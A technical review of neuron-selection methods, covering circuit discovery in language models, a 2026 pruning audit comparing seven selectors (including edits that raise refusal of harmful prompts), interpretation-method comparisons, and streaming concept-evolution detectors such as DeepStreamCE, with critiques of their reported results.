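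They scored each neuron on 300 pairs for each of four sentence patterns and kept the top $k$. They call this set a circuit and count a neuron separately at each token. To test it, they set every other MLP neuron to its average activation and measured the score difference on 40 held-out pairs. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})},$$

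where $m(\text{none})$ is the score difference with all the neurons at their averages. If the full model favours the right verb by 5, the model without its neurons by 1 and the circuit by 4.6, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. A second measure, completeness (not the property of integrated gradients), applies the same formula after averaging only the circuit's neurons. It should be near zero, because a good circuit leaves nothing behind that can do the job.

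About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. This was possible partly because the method used the neurons' own activations. Earlier work had mostly used the MLP's output, where each number mixes many neurons, and the switch made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The other change was replacing integrated gradients with RelP, which closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features and cut the backward passes from ten to one.

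Scoring doesn't require paired sentences, which is useful because new data rarely comes in matched pairs. When Arora and colleagues used zero as the reference value instead of a second sentence, RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients.

In another experiment, they asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked 23 with clear descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Only the group for the word "state" had no effect on the top answer. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

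The hundred neurons in the grammar result don't perform the task by themselves, since the attention layers kept working normally throughout. The result also covers only sentences built from four templates, and grammatical number is a simple either-or property. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. RelP's advantage may be specific to small units. On a separate benchmark that ranks attention heads and whole MLP layers, its average error was 0.08, the same as that of ordinary attribution patching.

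Circuits can be smaller still if they don't have to be complete. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used RelP on Pythia-1B, a smaller open model, and reduced the circuit for subject-verb agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head. This circuit was nearly as necessary and sufficient as the full set of candidates, which had about 6,000 times as many neurons. It covers one route by which the model carries the subject's number to the verb. At least one other attention head and some neurons that respond to prepositions carry the same information. Some of the neurons that act on the final answer reduce the model's preference for the correct verb, so a method that keeps only positive contributions would miss them.

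## Do the selected neurons matter? A 2026 test of seven selectors

If a selector works, deleting its lowest-ranked neurons should barely affect the model, and deleting its highest-ranked neurons should break the model. In July 2026, Eswar and colleagues ran both tests on language models, using rankings from seven selectors.

They deleted rows from the linear layers in both attention and MLPs. Each row produces one of its layer's output numbers. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, every MLP neuron has one gate row and one up-projection row, and setting either to zero makes the neuron's output zero. These rows make up two thirds of the model's 1,376,256 rows. The rest compute attention or add the MLP's result to the running total.

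### Seven rankings and what they cost

| Selector | Score for a row | Cost class |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random number, with results averaged over three draws | Trivial |
| Magnitude | Average absolute weight | Trivial |
| Wanda | Each absolute weight times the typical size of its input, summed | Low (forward passes) |
| Mean activation | Average absolute output | Low (forward passes) |
| LRP | Relevance traced back from the next-token prediction | Medium (one backward pass) |
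| Integrated gradients | Gradients at 16 points along a path from zero | High (16 backward passes) |
| Consensus-2 | Average of the row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients | High |

Magnitude and Wanda come from work on pruning, which shrinks models by removing weights. Eswar and colleagues computed the scores on 128 passages of Wikipedia text, each up to 128 tokens. They tested five models: the 1B and 3B versions of LLaMA-3.2, the 8B version of LLaMA-3.1, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. For each model they put the rows of all layers into a single ranking, set the lowest 30% to zero without retraining, and measured the damage on other Wikipedia text. They then started again from the intact model and removed the highest 30%. They repeated both tests at rates from 5% to 90%, in steps of 5%.

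### Removing the lowest-ranked rows

The measure of damage is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\Big),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $T$ is the number of tokens. If the model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen evenly among four tokens each time. LLaMA-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Anything higher means that the model is confidently wrong.

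The table gives results for LLaMA-3.1-8B at 30%. Accuracy is the average over eight benchmarks after removing the lowest-ranked rows. Stability is the correlation between a selector's ranking from 8 passages and its ranking from all 128.

| Selector | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10.6 | 10.6 | 67.1% | |
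| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | 31.6% | |
| Magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 30.8% | |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 28.5% | 0.9998 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 29.9% | 0.994 |
| LRP | 830 | 8,320,000 | 29.2% | 0.913 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 | 38.3% | 0.965 |
| Consensus-2 | 66 | 1,540,000 | 39.2% | 0.945 |

Removing the rows that were least active on average left the model worse than uniform guessing. Removing the rows ranked lowest by integrated gradients did far less harm, but perplexity still rose to 98, nine times that of the intact model. With LRP, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. At 10%, integrated gradients kept perplexity at 18.3 and accuracy at 58.4%, compared with 219 and 32.5% for LRP and 8,689 and 27.7% for mean activation.

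Much of LRP's advantage over random removal comes from choosing the right layers. Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as LRP had, but picked them at random. Perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 for LRP's own rows. On Qwen3-8B it was 649 for the random rows and 724 for LRP's. When they did the same for integrated gradients, the random rows did much worse than the selected ones, with a perplexity of 1,301 against 98 on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Integrated gradients therefore identifies dispensable rows within a layer, while at this removal rate LRP seems to identify only dispensable layers.

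The single ranking across layers may also put mean activation at a disadvantage. Output sizes typically differ between types of layer, so pruning by raw activation can remove most of a layer whose outputs are small but essential. On Qwen3-8B, removing the least active 10% of neurons gave a perplexity of 18,600, compared with 373 for a random 10%. Summit and many other activity-based methods avoid this problem by ranking neurons within each layer, but the audit's general test doesn't include a version of mean activation that does this.

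Gemma-3-12B is an exception. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% under mean activation or Wanda left its perplexity at 19.0, while doing the same under integrated gradients raised it to 57.1. This may be because Gemma-3-12B also contains an image encoder, whose rows never activate on text, but LRP and integrated gradients should have given those rows low scores too. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% under mean activation raised perplexity to 39 trillion.

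Eswar and colleagues also conclude that rows on which LRP and integrated gradients disagree carry a stronger signal than rows on which they agree. Removing the rows that were in LRP's lowest 30% but not in integrated gradients' lowest 30% gave a perplexity of 28, compared with 66 for Consensus-2. But the overlap between the two lists implies that this set holds only about 10% of the model's rows, unless Eswar and colleagues added other rows to it. Removing the lowest 10% under Consensus-2 gave a perplexity of 16.2, so the smaller size of the set could explain the result.

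### A stable ranking can be wrong

Researchers often check whether a selector's ranking changes across different data samples. Mean activation is very stable on this test, with a correlation of 0.994, and Wanda is almost perfectly stable. But both are far worse than LRP at finding neurons that matter, even though LRP is the least stable of the five selectors that use data.

A selector can be stable without finding the rows that influence the output. For example, sorting rows by their position in the model file would give a stability of exactly 1 but wouldn't identify the influential ones. Each row's usual level of activity changes little between passages, so a few passages are enough to estimate it, whether or not the row affects the output. More data made Wanda's selection worse. Perplexity after removing its lowest 30% of rows rose from about 197,000 with 8 passages to 360,000 with 128,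 while with LRP it fell from 1,092 to 830.

Changing the text gave a similar result. Eswar and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with C4, a collection of general web pages, and mean activation's two lists of rows to remove overlapped by 94%. LRP's two lists overlapped by only 65%, yet removing the rows on its C4 list did slightly less damage than removing those on its Wikipedia list, giving a perplexity of 732. Integrated gradients was more sensitive to the change, with perplexity rising from 98 with its Wikipedia list to 206 with its C4 list.

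### Removing the highest-ranked rows

Most of the families in this report are meant to find the most important neurons, so removing the highest-ranked rows is the more relevant test for them. Mean activation does much better on this test. At 30% removal, it produced higher perplexity than integrated gradients on LLaMA-3.2-1B (1.76 million against 821,000) and on Qwen3-8B (311 million against 26.8 million).

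However, every model had already collapsed at 30%, which makes these numbers hard to interpret. The table shows what happens at lower rates.

| Model (intact perplexity) | Highest-ranked rows removed | Random | Mean activation | LRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B (16.5) | 5% | 15,100 | 298,000 | 387,000 | 260,000 |
| | 10% | 13,900 | 300,000 | 800,000 | 477,000 |
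| LLaMA-3.2-3B (13.3) | 5% | 882 | 164,000 | 259,000 | 290,000 |
| | 10% | 9,042 | 459,000 | 353,000 | 215,000 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (10.6) | 5% | 101 | 715,000 | 611,000 | 653,000 |
| | 10% | 22,600 | 1.35 million | 5.12 million | 1.08 million |
| Qwen3-8B (18.6) | 5% | 91 | 57,600 | 1.29 billion | 110 billion |
| | 10% | 3,240 | 5.64 million | 287 million | 1.52 billion |
| Gemma-3-12B (19.0) | 5% | 44 | 13.4 million | 603 trillion | 815 trillion |
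| | 10% | 1,567 | 650 million | 343 trillion | 1,760 trillion |

On the three LLaMA models, removing the top 5% by mean activation damages the model about as much as removing the top 5% under either attribution method. Attribution does much more damage on Qwen and Gemma, but those models collapse under mean activation too. Once a model is worse than uniform guessing, a higher perplexity mostly means that it puts more probability on wrong tokens, so the ratio between two such perplexities is weak evidence of which rows matter more.

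Removing a random 5% of rows from LLaMA-3.1-8B gave a perplexity of 101, while removing the most active 5% gave 715,000. High activity therefore does help to identify rows the model needs, even though low activity is a poor guide to which rows can be removed safely. The random results vary a lot, though, and removing 5% gave 5,647 when Eswar and colleagues drew random rows for the other half of the experiment.

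These tests can't show which selector ranks the most influential rows first, because the smallest step, 5%, removes about 69,000 rows from LLaMA-3.1-8B. Arora and colleagues could control the model's choice of verb with about 100 neurons. Removing 10, 100 and 1,000 rows would distinguish the selectors better.

The size of the collapse also distorts the audit's summary score, the "validity gap", which is the perplexity after removing the highest-ranked rows minus the perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked ones. The first perplexity is usually so large that the second barely affects the gap. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, mean activation has a gap of 1.67 million and integrated gradients only 820,000, although the perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked rows is 156 times lower with integrated gradients. The difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities seems a fairer summary, at 2.9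 for mean activation and 7.2 for integrated gradients.

### Is zero a fair replacement?

Setting rows to zero can put a network in a state that never occurred in training, so the damage may come from that unfamiliar state rather than from the loss of the rows. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and lists several alternatives, including a constant chosen to do the least harm.

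The choice of replacement value can change a ranking. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads, the attention heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when other heads fail. When heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one alone, the AUROC for finding the backups was 0.603 with zero as the replacement and 0.753 with the head's average activation.

Eswar and colleagues give four replies. Both halves of their test zero the same number of rows, so they expect any general disruption from zeroing to cancel when they subtract the two perplexities. Random rows produce a gap that is close to zero or negative, so zeroing by itself doesn't create the difference between selectors. In their experiments on refusal, random rows from the same layers don't reproduce the effect. Those experiments also require the edited model to keep working on ordinary text, so a broken model can't count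 as a success.

The subtraction argument doesn't hold for perplexity. A shock that adds the same amount to the loss in both halves multiplies both perplexities by the same factor, so it also multiplies the gap. The random controls are stronger evidence and show that it matters which rows are set to zero, but they don't show that the selectors would rank the same with another replacement value. Attribution scores may have an advantage because LRP and integrated gradients measure contributions relative to zero, and the test sets rows to zero. Repeating the test with average activations, which Arora and colleagues used to test their circuits, would show how large any advantage is.

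### Two different sets with the same effect

The second part of the audit tests whether selectors can find the rows behind refusals of harmful requests. Eswar and colleagues took 64 pairs of harmful and similar harmless prompts and measured whether the model favoured words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", or a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They then used LRP or integrated gradients to score how much each row pushed the model towards compliance. Rows that pushed more towards compliance on harmful prompts than on harmless ones ranked highest, with a penalty for rows that matter for ordinary text. Setting the top-ranked rows to zero should make the model refuse more harmful requests.

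On prompts about hate, the refusal rate of LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 48.8% to 82.4% with rows selected by LRP and to 84.4% with rows selected by integrated gradients, while refusals of the matched harmless prompts stayed below 2%. Random rows lowered the rate to 38.4%, and rows chosen by mean activation lowered it to 12.4%. In a separate control, random rows from the same layers as LRP's gave an average refusal rate of 27.4%, compared with 81.4% for LRP's rows. So LRP picked out the right rows within layers here, unlike in the first test.

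The edits have side effects. On a harder set of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals rose from about 30% to 78% with LRP and 81% with integrated gradients. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 51% by 22 percentage points with LRP and 27 with integrated gradients.

The two methods reached similar refusal rates with largely different rows. Eswar and colleagues took the top 1% of rows under each method and divided the number of rows on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was between 3% and 6% for every model and type of harm. For hate on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the overlap was 5.9%, so the two lists of about 13,800 rows share about 1,530. Two random lists of that size would share about 140.

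This suggests that refusal has no single correct set of rows, and that many different sets are enough. The evidence is incomplete, because the 1,530 shared rows might account for most of the effect. Zeroing the shared rows and the others separately would settle this. The refusal rates above also came from edits that used lists of other lengths, 2% of rows for LRP and 0.5% for integrated gradients.

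The overlap between two lists can depend strongly on how many top neurons are compared. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, two versions of RelP differed only in whether gradients could pass through later MLP layers. They agreed on 42 of their top 50 neurons, but on only 356 of their top 1,024. The refusal lists could likewise agree more at the top than the 3% to 6% overlap suggests.

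*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* examines redundancy among six neurons in LLaMA-3.1-8B that make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The researchers kept these six and a few always-active neurons, silenced all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, and then removed every possible combination of the six. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities stay the same.

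| Neurons kept from the group of six | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Four, without the strongest neuron and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| Three, without a further neuron | 2.20 |
| Only the strongest neuron | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons has almost no effect, so a selector that ablates neurons one at a time would rate them all unimportant, although the group is essential. Other behaviours depend on a single neuron. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

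### The 2023 comparison: agreement as a test

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (NeurIPS 2023), Fan, Dalvi and colleagues compared six ways of ranking neurons by how well they represent a concept, such as a part of speech. They treated agreement between methods as evidence that the methods were right. They used the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons.

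Their methods start from activations and don't trace back from the output:

- Probeless subtracts a neuron's average activation on all other words from its average on words that belong to the concept.
- IoU counts the words on which the neuron is strongly active and that also belong to the concept, then divides by the number of words for which either is true.
- Lasso, Ridge and LCA train a linear classifier to recognise the concept and rank neurons by the size of their weights. They differ in how they penalise large weights.
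- The Gaussian method fits a normal distribution to the activations, then adds neurons one at a time, always taking the one that best improves its predictions.

Fan and colleagues rejected a common test that trains a new classifier on the selected neurons and measures its accuracy. With 100 neurons from BERT, accuracy was 0.92 with random selection and 0.98 with the best method, so the classifier could learn the task from almost any neurons.

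The 2026 test compared the methods by voting. Each method's top 10, 30 or 50 neurons counted as its votes, and a method scored highly if its list overlapped with a combined ranking from all the methods. Probeless scored highest at 0.532, followed by LCA at 0.514 and Lasso at 0.473. The Gaussian method scored 0.169 and random selection 0.021. Some pairs of methods selected many of the same neurons. For example, Probeless and LCA shared up to 66% of their neurons in BERT's first layer.

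Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can outvote the rest, and three of their six methods are linear classifiers that differ only in the penalty. The audit's data show how serious this problem can be. For the lists of lowest-ranked attention rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B at 30%, leaving out Random and Consensus-2, each method's average overlap with the other four is 0.42 for Wanda, 0.41 for mean activation, 0.35 for magnitude, 0.20 for integrated gradients and 0.15 for LRP. A vote would therefore favour Wanda and mean activation over the two attribution methods, although the lists from Wanda and mean activation did hundreds of times more damage to the model.

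### Newer tests and the missing family

Together, the two studies cover most of the five families, at least in simplified form. The audit includes activation magnitude and backpropagation. The 2023 comparison includes Probeless, which uses class averages but no clustering, and IoU, whose cut-off for strong activity resembles top-k selection. Neither study tested nearest-neighbour methods.

Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) ran the closest test in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, using three small language models they had fine-tuned on tasks such as fact-checking. For each test input, they found the training examples that most influenced the prediction and collected the most important neuron from each. They compared these neurons with the ones integrated gradients picked for the input itself. On the fact-checking task, setting the top 100 neurons from integrated gradients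 to zero left 67.8% of OPT-125m's predictions unchanged, compared with 96% to 99% for the neurons collected from training examples.

This is weak evidence against selecting neurons through similar past inputs. Yu and colleagues chose the examples by their influence on the prediction instead of the similarity of their activations. Several examples may also have contributed the same neuron, which would make that set smaller. Even removing the neurons selected by integrated gradients had little effect in most of their tests. In Pythia-410m, at least 99.8% of predictions stayed the same after they removed the method's top 100 neurons.

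In April 2026, Wang, Hu and Jiang (*From Heads to Neurons*) silenced each selector's top 1% of MLP neurons in two models that answer questions about images. This is few enough neurons to compare the selectors at the top of their rankings. The table gives the drop in accuracy on those questions as a share of the original accuracy.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.9% | 2.5% |
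| How often the neuron is active | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| Mean activation | 6.8% | 22.1% |
| Direct contribution to the answer | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| Patching groups of neurons | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| QRNCA, a gradient-based method | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| HONES, the new method | 27.3% | 36.5% |

HONES, which needs no gradients, first finds the attention heads that matter most for the task. It then disrupts each one and measures how much every neuron's direct contribution to the answer falls.

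Mean activation nearly matches the gradient-based method on Qwen2.5-VL but selects much less influential neurons on LLaVA. This fits the audit's results at 5%, where removing the most active rows was sometimes as damaging as removing those chosen by attribution. It also suggests that activity is an unreliable guide, since how well it works depends on the model. Wang and colleagues also tested the activity-based methods on three other tasks, but their results for reading text in images are identical for both models, which looks like a copying error.

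## Selecting neurons on a data stream: DeepStreamCE

Chambers and colleagues ruled out backward passes for data streams, even though selectors that use them mostly did better than activity-based ones when researchers removed neurons. They wanted to detect concept evolution and alert the user as soon as possible. Concept evolution happens when a class the network never learned starts to appear in the stream, like the foxes in the section on class averages. Before building a detector, they checked whether existing methods from the five families were suitable.

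### The verdicts

Chambers and colleagues found the computation for top-k selection acceptable, because Summit needs only a forward pass, but considered the method suitable only for convolutional networks. They rejected matrix factorisation because each image needs its own factorisation, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors because it requires too much computation even with hashing, and the effective path because it needs a backward pass.

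The DeepStreamCE paper describes CNNVis and ActiVis without saying whether class averages would work on a stream. Chambers's doctoral thesis, *A Streaming Approach to Data Discrepancy Detection and Adaptation* (2024), repeats the review and adds that averaging requires several examples of the same class, which aren't available when a class has only just appeared. Neither the paper nor the thesis measures how long any of the reviewed systems takes.

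### How DeepStreamCE works

DeepStreamCE monitors a VGG16 network that Chambers and colleagues trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, such as ships and trucks. In the offline phase, it runs 5,000 training images per class through the network and reads the activations of eight layers. For a 32 by 32 pixel image, these layers produce 47,104 activations: 16,384 from one layer of the third convolutional block, 16,384 from two layers of the fourth, 6,144 from all three layers of the fifth, and 8,192 from two fully connected layers.

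An autoencoder then reduces the 47,104 activations to 100 numbers. This separate network learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Each of the 100 numbers combines all the activations, so DeepStreamCE doesn't return a list of important neurons. The only selection is the researchers' manual choice of eight layers.

The last step uses Micro-cluster-based Continuous Outlier Detection (MCOD), a clustering method for streams. MCOD treats a point as an outlier if fewer than $k$ other points lie within a distance $R$ of it. To avoid comparing every pair of points, it forms micro-clusters of at least $k+1$ points within $R/2$ of a centre. Any two of these points are at most $R$ apart, so none can be an outlier. MCOD can therefore classify a new point within $R/2$ of the centre as normal by comparing it only with the centre.

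DeepStreamCE keeps separate micro-clusters for each class, built from training images that the network classified correctly. The system compares each new image with the clusters for its predicted class. It reports a known class if the image lies within $R/2$ of a cluster centre, and a new class if it lies more than $3R/2$ away. The published rule doesn't cover the distances in between. New images never join the clusters, so storage stays at about 2 megabytes per class however long the stream runs.

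### OpenMax, the method it competes with

Chambers and colleagues compared DeepStreamCE with OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015). For each class, OpenMax stores the mean activation vector of the layer just before the output probabilities, taken over correctly classified training images. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances between those images' activation vectors and the mean. The distribution gives the probability $W_j(d_j)$ that an image at distance $d_j$ from the mean of class $j$ is an outlier.

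For a new image, OpenMax moves part of the score $v_j$ of each leading class to an added class called "unknown":

$$\hat v_j = v_j\Big(1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,W_j(d_j)\Big), \qquad \hat v_0 = \sum_j (v_j - \hat v_j),$$

where $i$ is the rank of class $j$ and $\alpha$ is the number of leading classes that OpenMax adjusts. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10 and the top class has a score of 8 and an outlier probability of 0.75. OpenMax moves 8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 5.4 to "unknown" and leaves 2.6, so it rejects the image if the other scores are small. The algorithm printed in the paper uses one minus the outlier probability, which would take the most from the most typical images, but the accompanying text describes the version given here.

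### Results on eight set-ups

In each test run, Chambers and colleagues gave DeepStreamCE 250 images of the two known classes and 250 of a new one. They averaged the results of four runs and report the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are new) and recall (the share of new images that the system flags). The fourth column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall, so it is approximate.

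| Known classes | New class | New images flagged | Known images flagged | F-measure, DeepStreamCE | F-measure, OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, automobile | Frog | 57% | 15% | 0.638 | 0.284 |
| Ship, truck | Cat | 41% | 26% | 0.436 | 0.170 |
| Airplane, truck | Deer | 51% | 26% | 0.518 | 0.081 |
| Ship, truck | Bird | 50% | 25% | 0.531 | 0.158 |
| Airplane, ship | Bird | 19% | 17% | 0.281 | 0.206 |
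| Ship, truck | Automobile | 5% | 9% | 0.088 | 0.104 |
| Cat, frog | Deer | 85% | 58% | 0.698 | 0.000 |
| Cat, deer | Horse | 27% | 24% | 0.357 | 0.182 |

DeepStreamCE had the higher F-measure on seven of the eight set-ups. However, a detector that flagged every image would have an F-measure of 0.667, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. DeepStreamCE beat that only on cats, frogs and deer, where it also flagged more than half of the known images. It separated frogs from vehicles better, although its F-measure there was lower. In three set-ups with similar-looking classes, it flagged new images about as often as known ones or less often.

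The comparison also puts OpenMax at a disadvantage. Its tests had twice as many known images as new ones, which lowers the precision of any detector that raises false alarms. OpenMax relies on related classes responding together, as when a photograph of a shark raises the scores for other sharks and for whales, and a network with two classes has hardly any such pattern. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the whole gap. OpenMax flagged fewer than a quarter of the new images in every set-up, so a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off, such as AUROC, would be more informative.

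DeepStreamCE's settings, $k$ = 80 and $R$ = 0.04, came from experiments that compared precision and recall. Calculating precision and recall requires labelled images of a new class, which a real system wouldn't have in advance.

### Why 324 milliseconds is hard to interpret

On a cloud machine with four T4 GPUs, DeepStreamCE took an average of 324 milliseconds per image, or about three images per second, while OpenMax took 257 milliseconds. DeepStreamCE's time covers reading the activations, compressing them and clustering.

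The amount of arithmetic can't explain this. If the autoencoder compresses the activations with a single layer, it needs 4.7 million multiply-adds, and comparing the result with all 5,000 stored images of a class would take another 0.5 million. Together that is less than 2% of the multiply-adds in VGG16's forward pass. DeepStreamCE uses MOA, a Java toolkit for data streams, through software that connects it to Python, so moving data between the two may have taken much of the time.

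In the thesis, OpenMax on VGG16 took 25 to 45 milliseconds per image on a laptop, which supports this explanation. The 2020 timings therefore probably reflect the software more than what the methods require.

### Faster summaries of the activations

In the thesis, Chambers dropped the autoencoder because training it took a lot of memory and computing power. The replacement system, DeepStreamOS, compares neighbouring layers using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions $p$ and $q$ differ:

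$$D_{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12 (p+q),$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence. DeepStreamOS flattens each layer into a list, rescales the values, and adds zeros to the shorter lists so that all have the same length. It then calculates one divergence for each pair of neighbouring layers. VGG16 has 20 layers that it can read, so an image becomes 19 numbers, which go to an MCOD clusterer as before.

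Chambers argues that this doesn't assume any one-to-one relationship between the neurons of two layers. But the formula compares the two lists entry by entry, so the order of the neurons affects the result. Two layers with rescaled activations of (0.75, 0.25) have a divergence of zero. Swapping the neurons in one of them raises it to 0.19, even though the network could compute the same function. The order stays fixed for a given network, so the 19 numbers can still serve as a fingerprint of the image, but they don't measure how different two layers are.

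DeepStreamOS took about 6 milliseconds per image on the laptop, compared with 29 for OpenMax and 599 for the Extreme Value Machine, another method for recognising unknown classes. Its average F-measures for two networks, two datasets and two kinds of new class ranged from 0.660 to 0.720. The tests contained equal numbers of known and unknown images, so flagging everything would again score 0.667. For MobileNet, a network with 88 readable layers, two of the averages were exactly 0.667 with a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that the detector flagged every image in those tests. These scores are weak evidence that DeepStreamOS detects new classes.

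A third system, AdaDeepStream, also retrains the network and was tested with two ways of summarising the activations. The first calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each layer and the last layer, and between neighbouring layers, which took 15.7 milliseconds per image. The second, adapted from an image search technique, keeps the strongest activations of each convolutional block's pooling layer and the matching values from the block's first layer, then averages them in sections. It took 8.5 milliseconds. Both timings come from a workstation with an RTX A6000 GPU, so they aren't comparable with the laptop timings.

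AdaDeepStream trains a decision tree on the summaries and tracks how often the tree's predictions disagree with the network's. When disagreements increase sharply, a person labels the current window of images, which provides the examples of the new class that the system lacks. The system then retrains the network's final layers in about 7.7 seconds. With the image-search summary, on CIFAR-10 with eight known classes and two new ones, accuracy after retraining was between 54% and 89%, depending on how the new classes arrived. Chambers compared AdaDeepStream with versions that used four other retraining methods and with two complete rival systems. AdaDeepStream was the most accurate in six of the seven arrival patterns.

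### Testing the verdicts

The table lists the resources each family needs, using the representative systems and counts from the earlier sections. It splits backpropagation in two because the effective path and gradient scores need very different amounts.

| Family | Passes per input | Extra work per input | Stored data | Labels | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k selection | 1 forward | A sort, well under a millisecond | None | None for a single image | Ranked neurons |
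| Activation magnitude, with factorisation | 1 forward | About a sixth of a forward pass for one layer, two passes for nine | None | None | Unranked groups of channels |
| Class averages | 1 forward | A table lookup | 4.2 million means for VGG16 and 1,000 classes | Needed offline | The same list for every image of a class |
| Nearest neighbours | 1 forward | 1.5 forward passes for an exact search of 10,000 images | 1.9 GB for those images | Needed for the stored images | Similar images and a credibility score |
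| Backpropagation, effective path | 1 forward | 15 to 51 times the duration of a forward pass, in software | None for the path itself | None for the path itself | Unranked neurons and connections |
| Backpropagation, activation times gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | One multiplication per neuron | The activations of the current image | None | Ranked neurons |

The extra work per image for factorisation, path tracing and gradients doesn't grow as the stream gets longer, and neither does the work of searching a fixed store for nearest neighbours. At ten images a second, each image must be processed within 100 milliseconds. If a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds, the total estimated from operation counts is about 12 milliseconds with one layer factorised and about 20 with gradient scores. With a search of 10,000 stored images, the total is less than 50 milliseconds, including the time to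 read them from memory. All three fit within the limit, but tracing the effective path through a whole network does not.

The claim that backward passes are too slow is therefore right for the effective path in ordinary software but wrong for gradient scores. By the same standard, DeepStreamCE would also be too slow at 324 milliseconds.

The restriction on top-k selection applies to Summit's channel maxima but not to the whole family, since the selectors for language models rank individual neurons directly. Chambers's thesis describes one method that would work on a stream, ASH, which removes about 90% of a late layer's activations for every input and lightly adjusts the rest, without using training-data statistics.

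Averages and class paths can't be computed for a new class until data from it exist, however fast the hardware. Statistics from the old classes can still be used to detect that something has changed, as in OpenMax. A monitor that Chambers attributes to Hashemi stores each neuron's mean and standard deviation and uses them to define a normal range.

Gradient scores have a similar problem, even though they need no labels. A backward pass starts from an output score, and the network has no output for a class it never learned. If the network labels a fox "dog", the gradient scores show which neurons raised the "dog" score. Top-k selection and factorisation start from the activations, so they can still show which neurons are active on a fox. They can't show which of those neurons distinguish foxes from other animals.

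### Selecting offline and reading online

Many systems choose the neurons offline, as Zhou did with the 256 fear neurons, and read or compute only those online, so they don't spend computation on selection during use. Two language-model systems from 2026 do this to save computation, so both their speed and their accuracy can be measured.

*SelectInfer* runs models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with about 6.5 GB of usable memory, which is too little for the 3-billion-parameter models in its tests. It ranks neurons offline by their total activation over about 44 million tokens, which takes about five hours on a data-centre GPU for Llama3.2-3B. It makes one ranking for a particular task, such as translation, and another for a mixture of tasks.

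In most layers, the system then loads only 70% of the MLP neurons, taking the top 30% from the task ranking and the rest from the general ranking. It computes only 40% of the neurons, which are the task neurons plus another 10% that it chooses for each prompt. To choose these, it finds the most active neurons for each token of the prompt and counts how often each neuron appears, much as Summit counts channels over the images of a class.

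The table gives results for Llama3.2-3B. CoreInfer is an earlier method that chooses all its neurons from the prompt and keeps the whole model in memory. The 4-bit version rounds the weights to save space. SQuADv2 is a question-answering benchmark, and BLEU measures how closely a text, here a German-to-English translation, matches a reference.

| Method | Neurons loaded | Neurons computed | Tokens per second | SQuADv2 | BLEU |
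|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SelectInfer* | 70% | 40% | 9.85 | 22.6 | 25.7 |
| The same loaded neurons, all computed | 70% | 70% | not reported | 26.4 | 34.9 |
| CoreInfer | 100% | 40% | does not fit | 17.4 | 5.0 |
| CoreInfer with random loading | 70% | 40% | not reported | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 4-bit weights | 100% | 100% | 6.41 | 30.1 | 37.6 |

The system is about 1.5 times faster than the 4-bit version and 13 times faster than reading weights from disk as needed, which produced 0.75 tokens per second. Its translation score is about a third lower than the 4-bit version's, although the researchers describe the two as comparable in accuracy. The 4-bit version also needs half as much memory, 3.0 GB compared with 6.0 GB.

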